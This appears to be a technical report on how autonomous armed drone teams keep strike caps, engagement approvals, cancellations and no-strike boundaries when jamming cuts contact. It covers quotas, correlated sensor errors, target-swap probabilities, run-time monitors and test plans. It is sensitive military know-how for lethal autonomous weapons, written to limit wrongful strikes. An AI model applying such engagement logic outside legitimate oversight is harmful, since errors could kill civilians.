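A budget for civilian harm can fragment too. Suppose the mission's limit is 1.0 and each strike has an expected harm of 0.4, so the limit allows two strikes. If each of the three pairs applies the whole limit to itself, the team can make six strikes with a total expected harm of 2.4. If the planners instead divide the limit equally, each pair gets about 0.33 and none can strike. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 allow two strikes, but the remaining 0.2 is too little for another.

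Harm estimates also depend on what the other drones have done. After the northern pair hits the launcher, people may run there to help the wounded. The southern pair's estimate of 0.4, made before launch, would then be too low, so the total could exceed the limit even though each pair stayed within its share by its own estimate.

### What better software can't fix

When the team is split into two pairs that are out of contact, no software can both guarantee that the team stays within its strike cap and use every permitted strike. Suppose some software could do both, and that no drone has fired before the split and the team has two strikes left. If only the northern pair can reach the two targets, it must strike both, and the same is true of the southern pair if only it can reach them. If both pairs can reach the targets, each receives the same data as when it was the only pair there, so each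 strikes twice. The team then makes four strikes and breaks the cap. Software that prevents this must hold back in at least one of the first two cases, where both strikes were allowed.

This is a drone version of a proof that Gilbert and Lynch published in 2002 in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They consider a web service that must respond to every request (availability) and whose answers must always reflect the latest completed change (consistency). They divide its computers into two groups, drop every message between them, and make a change in one group. When the other group then receives a request, it gives the old answer because it hasn't learned of the change. The service could avoid giving a stale answer only by not responding, so it can't guarantee both consistency and availability while the groups can't communicate.

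Gilbert and Lynch also prove the result for computers with timers, so better clocks do not solve the problem. A timer lets a drone detect that the others have been silent for ten minutes, but not whether they fired.

The theorem is about a single stored value, and most of a mission's rules are less demanding. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out which rules copies of a database can keep without communicating during their operations. In their test, two copies start from the same valid state, each makes changes that obey the rule on its own copy, and the results are merged. If the merged state always obeys the rule, the copies never need to coordinate. If some merge breaks the rule, no implementation can keep it, stay available and bring the copies back into agreement without coordination.

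A ban on a particular value in a record passes this test, as does a minimum for a number that only goes up, but a maximum for such a number fails. The cap on strikes therefore fails, because the strike count only goes up. The box, the hospital and the deadline resemble bans on single records and should pass. Bailis and colleagues also examined a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier, and 10 of its 12 rules passed. That proportion can't be applied to military orders, but it suggests sorting the rules before building elaborate communications to protect all of them.

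Merging can also break the rule that a database must always contain at least one user. If two copies start with the same two users and each deletes a different one, each copy still has one user, but the merged database has none. A watch can lapse in the same way. Suppose drones 2 and 5 are both watching the road to the hospital and are short of fuel, and each may leave as long as the other stays. The link drops at 01:30. At 01:31 both leave, each with a record that the other was on watch.

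The planners could make drone 2 responsible for the watch and let it leave only after drone 5 confirms that it has taken over. If the confirmation gets lost, both drones stay, which wastes fuel but keeps the road under observation. Assigning a duty still gives weaker protection than assigning a quota, because an enemy who shoots down drone 2 can't make the team exceed its cap but can leave the road unwatched, even though no drone disobeyed.

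Silence also has opposite effects on different rules, and the CALM theorem helps to explain why. As *Keeping CALM* (2019) states it, a program can stay consistent without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn one. "Two drones have identified this vehicle as the launcher" is monotonic if drones can't withdraw an identification, because another report won't make it false. A drone that misses some of the reports will therefore wait when it could have acted.

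The condition "the team has made fewer than two strikes" is not monotonic, because a single late report can overturn it. A drone that misses this report will fire when it should have waited. Jamming therefore makes a team more cautious under a rule that requires confirmation but, unless the designers have added quotas, less cautious under a cap on strikes.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to programs with more than one permitted output and describes a way to avoid coordination that resembles a quota. A decision that rules out other outcomes normally needs coordination, but not if only one participant, its owner, may ever make it. For the six drones, planners could assign the radar to drone 1 and the launcher to drone 4. This doesn't work for decisions that involve two owners. In Hellerstein's database example, two owners who each put the same pair of transactions in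 order may choose opposite orders, so they have to agree. A command to hit the launcher only after the radar is down would need such an agreement between drones 1 and 4, and jamming could prevent it.

### Two drones with the same mistake

Planners often judge the value of a second opinion by multiplying error rates. Suppose each drone mistakes 5% of ordinary lorries for the launcher. If two drones look at the same ordinary lorry and their errors are independent, both are wrong $0.05\times0.05=0.25\%$ of the time.

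Errors that tend to occur together need another term. If $p$ is the error rate of each drone and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With a correlation of 0, the two drones' error rates simply multiply, and with a correlation of 1, the drones always err together. At 0.5 the result is $0.0025+0.5\times0.0475=0.02625$, or about 2.6%, more than ten times the figure for independent drones. If the box contains 40 lorries and both drones inspect each of them, independent errors would produce about one wrongly confirmed lorry every ten missions, and errors with a correlation of 0.5 would produce about one per mission.

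Software that misidentifies some objects more often than others can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 between the drones' errors. Let $q(o)$ be the chance that the software misidentifies object $o$, and suppose both drones run the same software. Even if nothing else connects them, the chance that both are wrong about an object is the average of $q(o)^2$, which equals $p^2$ plus the variance of $q$. Suppose the software always identifies nine lorries in ten correctly but gets the rest, perhaps those with a crane on the back, wrong slightly more than half the time. Its overall error rate $p$ is then about 5%, and the correlation is about 0.5. If one drone gets a lorry wrong, that lorry must be one of the difficult tenth, which the other drone also misidentifies slightly more than half the time.

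Drones from one production line share their code and may also share training images, an infrared sensor model and a file of target signatures, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all. Messages between drones can also make their identifications less independent. If drone 1 sends "launcher, 80% certain" before drone 2 has looked, and drone 2's software uses that report to interpret its own image, drone 2's identification will partly depend on drone 1's.

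Adding a third drone with the same software helps very little. In a simple model, all the drones share one result half the time and err independently the rest of the time. Two drones are both wrong 2.6% of the time, and three are all wrong 2.5% of the time. If their errors were always independent, all three would be wrong on only about one lorry in 8,000.

A drone with a different kind of sensor, or with software that another team trained on other images, should catch more mistakes than several extra copies of the same drone. Testers can check this by showing both kinds of drone the same lorries and counting how often both are wrong. Squaring a single drone's error rate is no substitute for this test, because it assumes that the drones' errors are independent.

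### Evidence from banks and office software

Recent research on rule-abiding agents that fail as a group mostly concerns commercial software. The closest match to the lorry problem is *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), in which several programs approve a bank's loans for two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. The bank has less data on one of the groups. Each program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's score, and a local check verifies that the program treats equal scores equally. Every program passes the check on every decision, but the group with less data still gets fewer loans, and the gap can exceed the limit the bank has set for its lending as a whole.

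The proof is rather easy because the local check was never designed to measure the gap, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result deliberately modest. It is useful here because it holds even if the programs don't communicate or coordinate. They share a weakness in their data, and adding more programs with the same weakness would not average it out.

They propose a monitor that observes all the programs together and reduces their authority when the overall figures drift. They expect it to work only if important actions pass through points of control and the monitor can measure the group's behaviour and respond before serious harm occurs. A bank can try to meet these conditions, but when a drone team has split in three, no monitor can observe all six drones. The remedy is therefore unavailable just when it is needed to enforce the cap. Their two simulations illustrate the mechanism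 but do not measure how often it occurs in real banks.

Instructions can also change as drones pass them on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways in which groups of software agents fail. One is that an agent hands on a task but omits or broadens a limit that came with it. If drone 1 received "strike the launcher unless it is within 500 metres of the hospital" and passed on "strike the launcher", drone 4 could follow its instructions and still hit the hospital grounds. Another is that agents misjudge when an approval or its withdrawal takes effect relative to an action they can't undo. Two drones could also break a limit without disobeying if each used the same approval.

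*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) examines why groups of honest, competent agents fail. The agents arrange meetings between students and a professor, with one, three, five or seven participants. In one set-up, every agent runs on the language model GPT-5.4, and in another, one agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8. A single agent with all the information could solve each task, so the difficulty comes from dividing the information and the work. The same is true of the drones' cap, which one computer with all six logs could enforce with a single addition.

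*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) points out that more capable agents do not necessarily form a more capable group, and examines which source of failure each change to the group's structure can repair. For the drones, a better detector would lower the 5% error rate but would not change the six strikes. Quotas would prevent the extra strikes but would not help with the lorries.

Testers can also miss a breach because the mission went well. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) describes a run that counted as a success in which agents had to choose between two verdicts. An analyst who investigated only failures would not have read its log. The drone mission with six strikes would probably count as a success too, because the drones wreck the radar and launcher and the helicopters get through. Testers therefore have to add up the strikes after every run, including successful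 ones.

These findings come from agents that exchange text, mostly in offices, and they give no failure rate for drones. *How to prevent Skynet from forming* (Calo, Verma and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers from IBM, Purdue University and British and American defence laboratories, addresses a related problem. It discusses mechanisms to stop military devices from becoming harmful when they manage themselves and set their own policies. A drone's quota is one policy it should not be able to set. If drone 3 could raise its own quota from zero to one after a long silence, the quotas would add up to more than the cap.

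### Would central planning remove the problem?

An engineer could reasonably object that the problem comes from letting the drones decide too much. A central planner could assign every strike, or the quotas could be tight enough that the group would obey the rule regardless of the split.

A planner on the ground can't help during jamming because it can't reach the drones. One lead drone could keep the count instead, and the others would check with it before firing. Gilbert and Lynch describe this arrangement for web services, where one designated computer holds the value and the others forward requests to it. The answers are correct, but a computer that can't reach the designated one can't answer. Of the six drones, only the pair that includes the lead drone could strike. If the targets turn up at random in the three parts of the box, as before, the team would average two-thirds of a strike,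 compared with 1.1 when the two quotas are in different pairs.

Planning before launch works better. The order "Drone 1 may strike the radar once, and drone 4 may strike the launcher once" gives each drone a quota and names its target, which prevents the six strikes however the team splits. The objection is therefore correct about caps. A designer who lets every subgroup apply the full cap has made an avoidable mistake, even if the drones couldn't communicate.

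Quotas also make the test easier. A tester can add up the quotas in the launch files once and then judge each drone by its own record, because the cap has become a set of individual rules. This works only if each drone carries the right file, and loading errors do happen. Golden Horde's first flight demonstration went wrong because of an improper software load. If the ground crew loads drone 1's file onto drone 3 as well, the team could make three strikes while every drone stays within its quota.

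The protection is more likely to be lost through a deliberate change to the rule. A commander who has watched a drone fly over the launcher without firing will want to loosen the rule, and the obvious change is to let a drone borrow a strike from another that has been silent for ten minutes. The team can then exceed its cap again whenever the silent drone is still flying, because the borrower can't tell a crashed drone from one behind the ridge. This risk is easy to miss because most silent drones may well have crashed. A commander who can't accept the lost strikes could instead approve a higher cap before launch and divide it among the drones.

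Neither remedy makes two identical detectors independent. A planner could send an infrared drone and a radar-imaging drone to look at each target, but the jamming may leave both infrared drones on one side of the ridge and both radar-imaging drones on the other. To be safe, the plan would have to put different sensors into every subgroup likely to form. A drone left alone can't get a new confirmation, so under the rule it may strike only what another drone identified before the split.

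## Engagement approval after contact is lost

After 01:20 nobody can give the six drones a new approval, so they have to rely on the ones they already hold. Those approvals can go out of date during the flight if, for example, the launcher drives away, or the drone assigned to attack it runs short of fuel and passes the job to another.

### What an approval has to contain

"You may hit the launcher" gives a drone very little to check. It is more useful to treat an approval as a record with separate fields, which the operator fills in and every drone stores. For the launcher, the record might look like this:

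| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who approved it | The mission commander |
| Target | This launcher, with its image and last known position, and no other vehicle of the same model |
| Place | Inside the box, at least 500 metres from the hospital's fence |
| End | Impact by 02:00 |
| Weapon | The munition that drone 4 carries |
| Number of attacks | One |
| Cancelled by | An order from the commander, or losing track of the launcher |

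The first risk is that a busy operator leaves the approval's end time blank. Depending on how it was programmed, the software may then reject the record or treat the approval as unlimited. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition official, as saying that the mental load is "literally overwhelming" operators. An overwhelmed pilot will probably accept whatever default values the screen offers, so testers need to find out what those are.

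A record can also become corrupted in storage. The operator's computer can add a digital signature, a code calculated from all the fields. A drone can use it to check whether the record has changed since it was signed, but not whether the commander approved the wrong vehicle.

### Expiry and clocks

Ordinary clock drift hardly matters in a one-hour mission, because a quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses only 0.07 seconds. Restarts and false time signals cause larger errors. Many drones take the time from navigation satellites, and an enemy who imitates those signals could set drone 5's clock back by ten minutes. The drone would then strike at 02:08, but its log would show 01:58.

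A restart is dangerous if the record contains the approval's duration instead of the time it expires. Suppose the software stores "valid for 60 minutes" and drone 5 reboots at 01:40. If the count starts again from zero, the approval lasts until 02:40, ten minutes after the helicopters cross.

The drone also has to allow for the munition's flight. If $t$ is the time on its clock, $\varepsilon$ the largest clock error that the designers consider plausible, $\tau$ the time from release to impact, and $T$ the deadline, it may release only when

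$$t+\varepsilon+\tau\le T.$$

With a possible clock error of 5 seconds and a flight of 40 seconds, the last permitted release is at 01:59:15. The drone can detect a false time signal by comparing satellite time with its own quartz counter. A ten-minute difference is far too large to be drift, so the drone should stop using satellite time.

### Handing the task to another drone

At 01:36 drone 4 is short of fuel and hands the launcher task to drone 5. Drone 4 should send the whole signed record with the task so that the conditions aren't lost, and drone 5 should refuse any task that arrives without that record.

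Even a complete record may not be valid for the new drone. If drone 5 carries a heavier warhead, the commander's judgement about harm to people near the launcher no longer applies, even though the target and deadline are the same. The record therefore needs a separate field for the weapon.

A handover also creates a second copy of an approval that is good for only one attack. Planners should assign the attack to one drone before launch, as with the quotas for the strike cap. Drone 4 must then give up its copy before drone 5 may use the new one. Otherwise two drones, or two trios after a split, could each use the same approval. A serial number helps with a smaller fault, in which a delayed duplicate of a used approval looks like a new one.

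### A cancellation that reaches half the team

Suppose friendly soldiers capture the launcher and the commander cancels the approval at 01:19. Drones 1 to 3 receive the cancellation, but the jamming starts before it reaches drones 4 to 6.

The drones can still exchange messages until about 01:30, so drone 1 has ten minutes to pass the cancellation on. This works only if the software accepts a cancellation from another drone, with the commander's signature as proof, and sends it promptly. Messages can be delayed even without jamming. A Ukrainian officer said that drones in one system had at one stage shared so much information that they overloaded their network, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima. Drones should therefore send cancellations before other messages.

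Old copies of an approval can also undo its cancellation. If drone 6 shares its stored copy of a cancelled approval with drone 1, and drone 1's software treats the last message received as the last one issued, the approval becomes valid again on drone 1. Each drone needs to keep a permanent list of the serial numbers of cancelled approvals.

None of this helps a drone that is already out of contact. For that case, the commander can issue short approvals that expire unless renewed. If approvals must be renewed every ten minutes, a drone can act on a cancelled one for at most ten minutes. But if jamming began at 01:20, every approval would expire by 01:30, and the team could strike nothing after that. When choosing the interval, the commander has to decide how much of the mission to give up to limit strikes on cancelled approvals.

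### The launcher and the lorry

The most dangerous failure may be one in which every field is correct and the drone applies the record to the wrong vehicle.

Suppose the launcher drives into a wood, and a lorry that looks much like it on an infrared camera enters from the other side. They pass each other under the trees, where drone 4 can't see them. Fifty seconds later both are in the open again, 200 metres apart. Drone 4 predicts the launcher's position from its last known speed and direction, and takes the vehicle nearer to that position to be the launcher.

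Let $d$ be the distance between the vehicles and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the prediction error in any one direction. Drone 4 picks the lorry if the prediction is off by more than half of $d$ towards it. With normally distributed errors, the chance is

$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the speed estimate is uncertain by 2 metres per second, $\sigma$ reaches 100 metres after 50 seconds, and the chance of a swap is 16%. At 50 metres it would be 2%, and at 200 metres 31%. A drone that tracks both vehicles through the gap does better, because it can compare two predictions with two sightings. With an independent 100-metre error on each, its chance of a swap falls to 8%.

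Usually nobody knows in advance how many similar vehicles will be about. Suppose they are scattered at random, with $\lambda$ of them per square kilometre, counting only those that the detector can't tell from the launcher. The chance that none lies within a distance $r$ of the predicted point is $e^{-\lambda\pi r^2}$. Averaging this over the launcher's own distance from that point gives

$$P(\text{swap})=\frac{2\pi\lambda\sigma^2}{1+2\pi\lambda\sigma^2}.$$

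| Position error $\sigma$ | 0.2 lookalikes per km² | 1 per km² | 4 per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 100 m | 1.2% | 6% | 20% |
| 200 m | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Forty lookalike vehicles spread evenly over the box would give a density of 0.2 per square kilometre, but vehicles gather on roads and around depots, so the right-hand column may be the realistic one near a village. Doubling the position error is as harmful as quadrupling the vehicle density.

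A handover adds to the error. If drones 4 and 5 each have a position uncertainty of 100 metres, the coordinates one sends to the other are uncertain by about 141 metres. With one lookalike per square kilometre, that raises the chance of a swap from 6% to 11%.

The formula can also give a value for the last field of the record. To keep the chance of a swap under 1% with one lookalike per square kilometre, $\sigma$ has to stay below 40 metres. At 2 metres per second, the approval should therefore lapse if the drone loses sight of the launcher for more than 20 seconds. With four lookalikes per square kilometre, the limit is 10 seconds. A commander who finds that too strict could require a fresh identification after the gap, ideally from a different kind of sensor.

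### Tests that expose each failure

Testers can produce all of these faults deliberately, with simulated weapons in place of real ones.

| Failure | What testers inject | What they record | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank field | An approval with no end time | Whether each drone accepts it | Every drone refuses it |
| Wrong clock | A restart at 01:40, and a false time signal on another drone | Each simulated impact, timed by the range's own clock | No impact after 02:00 |
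| Target swap | A lookalike that passes the launcher while the camera is blank | True tracks of both vehicles, and the drone's aim point | The drone never commits to the lookalike |
| Lost conditions | A handover message with one condition removed | The record that the second drone stores, and its commands | It refuses the task |
| Double use | A split just after a handover, then a late duplicate of the approval | Releases by all six drones | At most one release |
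| Partial cancellation | An order that reaches only three drones, once with the others in radio range and once without | When each drone learns of it, and what it does next | Every drone that could have heard stops promptly, and the others stop when their approval ends |

Each test also needs a matching case in which the approval is valid and the drone should attack. Otherwise, a drone that always refuses to attack would pass every test.

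Partial cancellation needs two scores, one for the individual drone and one for the team. A drone that strikes at 01:50 because no message could reach it has followed its software correctly, but the team has still attacked a launcher occupied by friendly soldiers. Reporting only the drone's score would hide a weakness in the plan, probably an end time that was too late.

### Abort, hold or continue

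A drone needs a fallback action for when it can't tell whether its approval still holds. It can abort and fly home, circle while it waits, or continue against approved targets only.

Aborting when contact is lost gives the best protection against a wrong strike, although it may take an armed drone back over friendly troops. It also lets the enemy defeat an attack by switching on a jammer. Links also fail for harmless reasons. The Ukrainian strike drone Hornet connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal, and steep dives sometimes break that connection, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. If the Hornet aborted at every loss of contact, it would sometimes call off an attack because it had begun its dive.

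Holding makes sense if the doubt might clear up, for example because another drone is on its way to identify the target. But circling uses fuel and keeps the drone within range of air defences, which in this mission include the launcher it is waiting to attack. The approval also gets older while the drone waits, and the drone has to be out of the helicopters' path by 02:30.

There is a strong military case for continuing an attack after contact is lost, and most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine. Many Ukrainian drones have "target lock", in which a person marks a target on the camera image and the drone keeps flying towards it if jamming cuts the link. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which found that autonomous guidance on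 the final approach raised the hit rates of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, because they no longer needed a stable link or a highly skilled pilot. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target without a link.

These figures come from attacks made very soon after approval. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, and its camera can usually follow the marked target throughout. The six drones might strike 40 minutes after losing contact with their operator, having lost sight of the launcher in between, so high hit rates with target lock are not evidence that they would find the right vehicle.

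A commander can combine the three actions: continue, hold and abort. The drone continues if the record is complete, the deadline leaves enough time, and it has not lost the target for longer than the limit. The drone holds if one of these conditions is in doubt but could still be settled before 02:00. Otherwise, it aborts. After release, the strike can be aborted only by steering the munition to an empty spot, if the munition can be steered.

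To test this, the range crew cuts contact at different moments, such as before the drone finds its target and just before release, and makes one condition fail at a time. The drone passes if it takes the action the commander assigned to that case. The crew should also let a hold run past the deadline to check that the drone goes home instead of attacking.

### What the US Air Force says and what it has tested

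Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. In February 2026, officials quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) wrote that a human retains authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing". By July the wording was broader. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator, who commands the aircraft at all times, can decide to release one.

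Taken literally, this would rule out any new attack after contact is lost, because nobody can command an aircraft they can't reach. But in the same release, General Dale White says that CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The release does not specify whether the aircraft may still fire if the link is lost just after the pilot has set the parameters and approved a target.

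The July test followed flights with an inert missile and simulations to check that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. According to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Anduril's YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and its software received data on a target's position. An operator beyond line of sight ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at the target, which existed only as data. The test shows that an operator's approval can reach a weapon over a working link. It involved only one aircraft and one target, so nothing was handed over to another drone and no copy of the approval could go astray.

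Other tests also kept a person in contact. Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) reports that a ground operator sent commands to General Atomics' YFQ-42A for more than four hours. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad orders to a single YFQ-44A, which worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Moving command into the air makes the "who approved it" field harder to manage. If a ground operator approves a target and a pilot then takes over, the aircraft needs rules for whether the approval still holds and which person can cancel it.

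The Air Force may have tested expired or cancelled approvals without publishing the results. General Kenneth Wilsbach, its chief of staff, declined to give Breaking Defense more details of the July shot, citing operational security.

### Ukrainian drone teams

Ukrainian units have used drone teams in combat with looser approvals than the launcher's. In September 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report on software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. In the report's full text at To Vima, an officer describes a common attack on a Russian trench with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. An operator gives the drones a zone to search and commands them to engage when they spot an enemy position. The drones then decide which of them releases the bombs and when.

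That approval specifies a place and a kind of target, but the article mentions no end time or way to cancel it. If the operator already knows which trench the drones will find, the approval is close to approving a single target. If not, the software decides what counts as an enemy position, and Swarmer's assurance that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger is harder to accept.

In May 2026 the company's chief executive, Alex Fink, described two procedures. Once the drones are in the area, either human pilots carry out the attacks manually, or operators select the targets and the drones attack them. Fink said the technology can't yet be trusted to judge whether a target is relevant, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). The same article quotes the head of a Ukrainian defence AI centre as saying that drone swarms were still in the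 test phase. The officer in the earlier report, however, said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. He and the head of the AI centre may mean different things by "swarm".

Neither article reports a comparison of what each operator approved with what the drones hit, including any attacks after the link dropped. Without that comparison, the hundred combat missions can't be used to test whether the drones attacked only what operators had approved.

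One developer has claimed that Ukrainian drones attacked people without a human choosing the target. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* report in which the developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, said that drones in a trial about two years earlier had found and struck people by themselves after launch. However, the CSIS study found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield. If his account is true, the approval for that trial covered anyone the software classified as an enemy.

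## No-strike areas and mission bounds

The launcher's approval requires the munition to land at least 500 metres from the hospital's fence. Once contact is lost, only equipment on the drone can enforce this requirement. The same equipment must also keep the drone inside the mission's 20-by-10-kilometre box.

The hospital rule covers only where munitions land, but an armed drone can crash or drop its munition by accident, so planners have good reason to keep the drone away from the hospital too.

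### Stored boundaries, a planner and a monitor

*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by NASA engineers Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, divides the job of keeping a drone within its limits into four steps: loading the limits, navigating within them, identifying an impending violation and acting to avoid it. For the six drones, the ground crew stores the corners of the box and the outline of the hospital before launch. The planner, the part of the autonomy software that chooses routes, rejects any route that crosses either boundary. A separate run-time monitor handles the last two steps, because the planner may have a bug or the drone may leave its route. The paper includes a fly-away from Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona, as an example of a drone that failed to stay in its area.

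ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is a civil standard for such monitors. It is meant for aircraft whose main software has not gone through the usual aviation checks. A simpler program that has gone through them compares the aircraft's behaviour with two lines. When the aircraft crosses the inner line, the trigger threshold, the monitor disconnects the main software and starts a recovery function, such as a turn away from the boundary. It can return control to the main software once the aircraft is back inside the threshold. The outer line is the limit itself, and under the standard, any crossing of it is a failure of the whole arrangement, even if the recovery had already begun.

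The drone has no time to turn if the threshold is too close to the limit, but the monitor will interrupt legal attacks if the threshold is too far away. ASTM therefore tells designers to choose a threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

Designers also have to work out where the monitor can detect trouble and the recovery function can fix it, and the standard permits use only there. This condition is hard to meet when a drone is jammed. A monitor that takes its position from the same sensors as the main software will have the same position error, so it may not intervene.

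The US Air Force has relied on a monitor of this type for years. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 went into a dive. The jet's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the rescue to introduce this kind of monitor. The monitor works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying, so engineers don't have to verify it again whenever the main software changes. The watchdog in the drone-team tests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, applied the same principle.

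The F-16's monitor had an easier task than a drone's would have, because pulling up is almost always the right way to avoid hitting the ground. An armed drone near a hospital may have several ways to avoid it, each with its own risks. An unguided munition can't be steered after release, so the monitor must predict the impact point and block the release if that point might be too close to the hospital.

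According to the Lieber Institute, the monitors in Shield AI's Hivemind are "aligned with" F3269-21. This describes their design but doesn't show how well they keep munitions away from protected places.

### The barrier condition

A monitor that waits until the drone reaches the boundary will react too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it is already unsafe because it can no longer stop in time.

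Engineers can build this foresight into a control barrier function. Let $h$ be a number that is positive on the permitted side of a line, zero on the line and negative beyond it. For a straight fence, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use

$$h=\mathbf{n}\cdot(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}_f)-\rho.$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the aircraft's position, $\mathbf{r}_f$ a point on the fence, $\mathbf{n}$ an arrow of length one pointing into the permitted area, and $\rho$ the distance to keep from the fence. For the hospital, $h$ can simply be the distance to it minus $\rho$. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

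$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. In words, the drone may approach the line, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must approach. With $\gamma=0.1$ per second, the value in the researchers' simulations, a drone 200 metres from the line may close in at up to 20 metres per second. At 50 metres the limit is 5 metres per second, and on the line it is zero. A drone that always obeys this condition never crosses.

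A safety filter checks every command from the autonomy software against the condition. It passes on a command that satisfies the condition and replaces any other with the closest command that does. This interferes less than switching to a recovery function, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) prefers switching for aircraft with limited computing power, objecting that barrier filters can alternate rapidly between commands and have to solve an optimisation problem in flight. Molnar and colleagues avoid the in-flight optimisation by combining all the limits into one, which gives a formula the computer can evaluate directly.

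Fixed-wing aircraft are harder to control this way because the filter's thrust, pitch and roll commands take time to change how fast the aircraft approaches the fence. One version of the filter by Molnar and colleagues accounted for the aircraft's velocity but couldn't make it bank. In simulation, it commanded the aircraft to stop in front of the fence, which would make a real one stall. A better version also accounted for turning. It made the aircraft fly parallel to the fence and kept overriding the original route, so a drone in that position would stay within the limit but get no closer to its target.

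The mathematical guarantee assumes the aircraft can carry out the filter's commands and its position is known. The researchers tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable but did not prove the commands would stay within an aircraft's limits. They tested the filter only in simulation, although the Air Force's Skyborg software has reacted to boundaries in real flights.

### How far away a drone must turn

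The threshold has to allow for the drone's position error, the distance it needs to turn, and the reach of its weapon's effects. If the drone lost satellite navigation $t$ minutes ago, the safety margin is

$$M(t)=E(t)+D+W.$$

The position error $E$ grows with time. A drone without satellite signals can use inertial navigation, which calculates its position from measured accelerations and rotations, so small measurement errors add up. Suppose the error is 10 metres when jamming starts at 01:20 and then grows by at most 30 metres per minute. That rate is about one nautical mile per hour, and the cheaper sensors in small drones can drift much faster.

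The turning distance $D$ has two parts. If the drone flies straight at the line at speed $v$, it covers $vt_r$ during the time $t_r$ that the monitor and controls need to react. It then turns through a quarter of a circle until it is parallel to the line, which brings it closer by one turn radius. At bank angle $\varphi$, the sideways part of the wings' lift gives an acceleration of $g\tan\varphi$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting this equal to $v^2/R$, the acceleration needed for a circle of radius $R$, gives

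$$D=vt_r+\frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}.$$

A drone flying at 40 metres per second travels 80 metres during a 2-second reaction time and has a turn radius of 282 metres at a 30-degree bank.

Finally, $W$ is the reach of the weapon's effects. The commander's limit of 500 metres already covers this, so adding a blast radius would count it twice. The total margin around the hospital is therefore $872+30t$ metres. The box limits only where the drone may fly, so planners can leave out $W$ at its edge.

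| Time | Largest position error | Margin from the hospital fence | Margin from the edge of the box | Usable part of the 200 km² box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 10 m | 870 m | 370 m | 178 km² |
| 01:30 | 310 m | 1,170 m | 670 m | 161 km² |
| 01:40 | 610 m | 1,470 m | 970 m | 145 km² |
| 02:00 | 1,210 m | 2,070 m | 1,570 m | 116 km² |

The launcher, which is the approved target, is 2 km from the hospital. The margin around the hospital reaches the launcher shortly before 01:58, and after that an armed drone can't fly over it. A fixed circle of 870 metres drawn at launch would still allow these flights, but it would have been too small from the moment the drift began.

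The result depends heavily on how the drift rate of 30 metres per minute is defined. If it is a median, half of all flights drift faster. A margin that covers 99 flights out of 100 then has to allow for 2.6 times as much drift, assuming errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction. That margin reaches the launcher before 01:35. A turning drone also moves with the air around it, so a wind of 10 metres per second towards the hospital adds about 140 metres to the margin.

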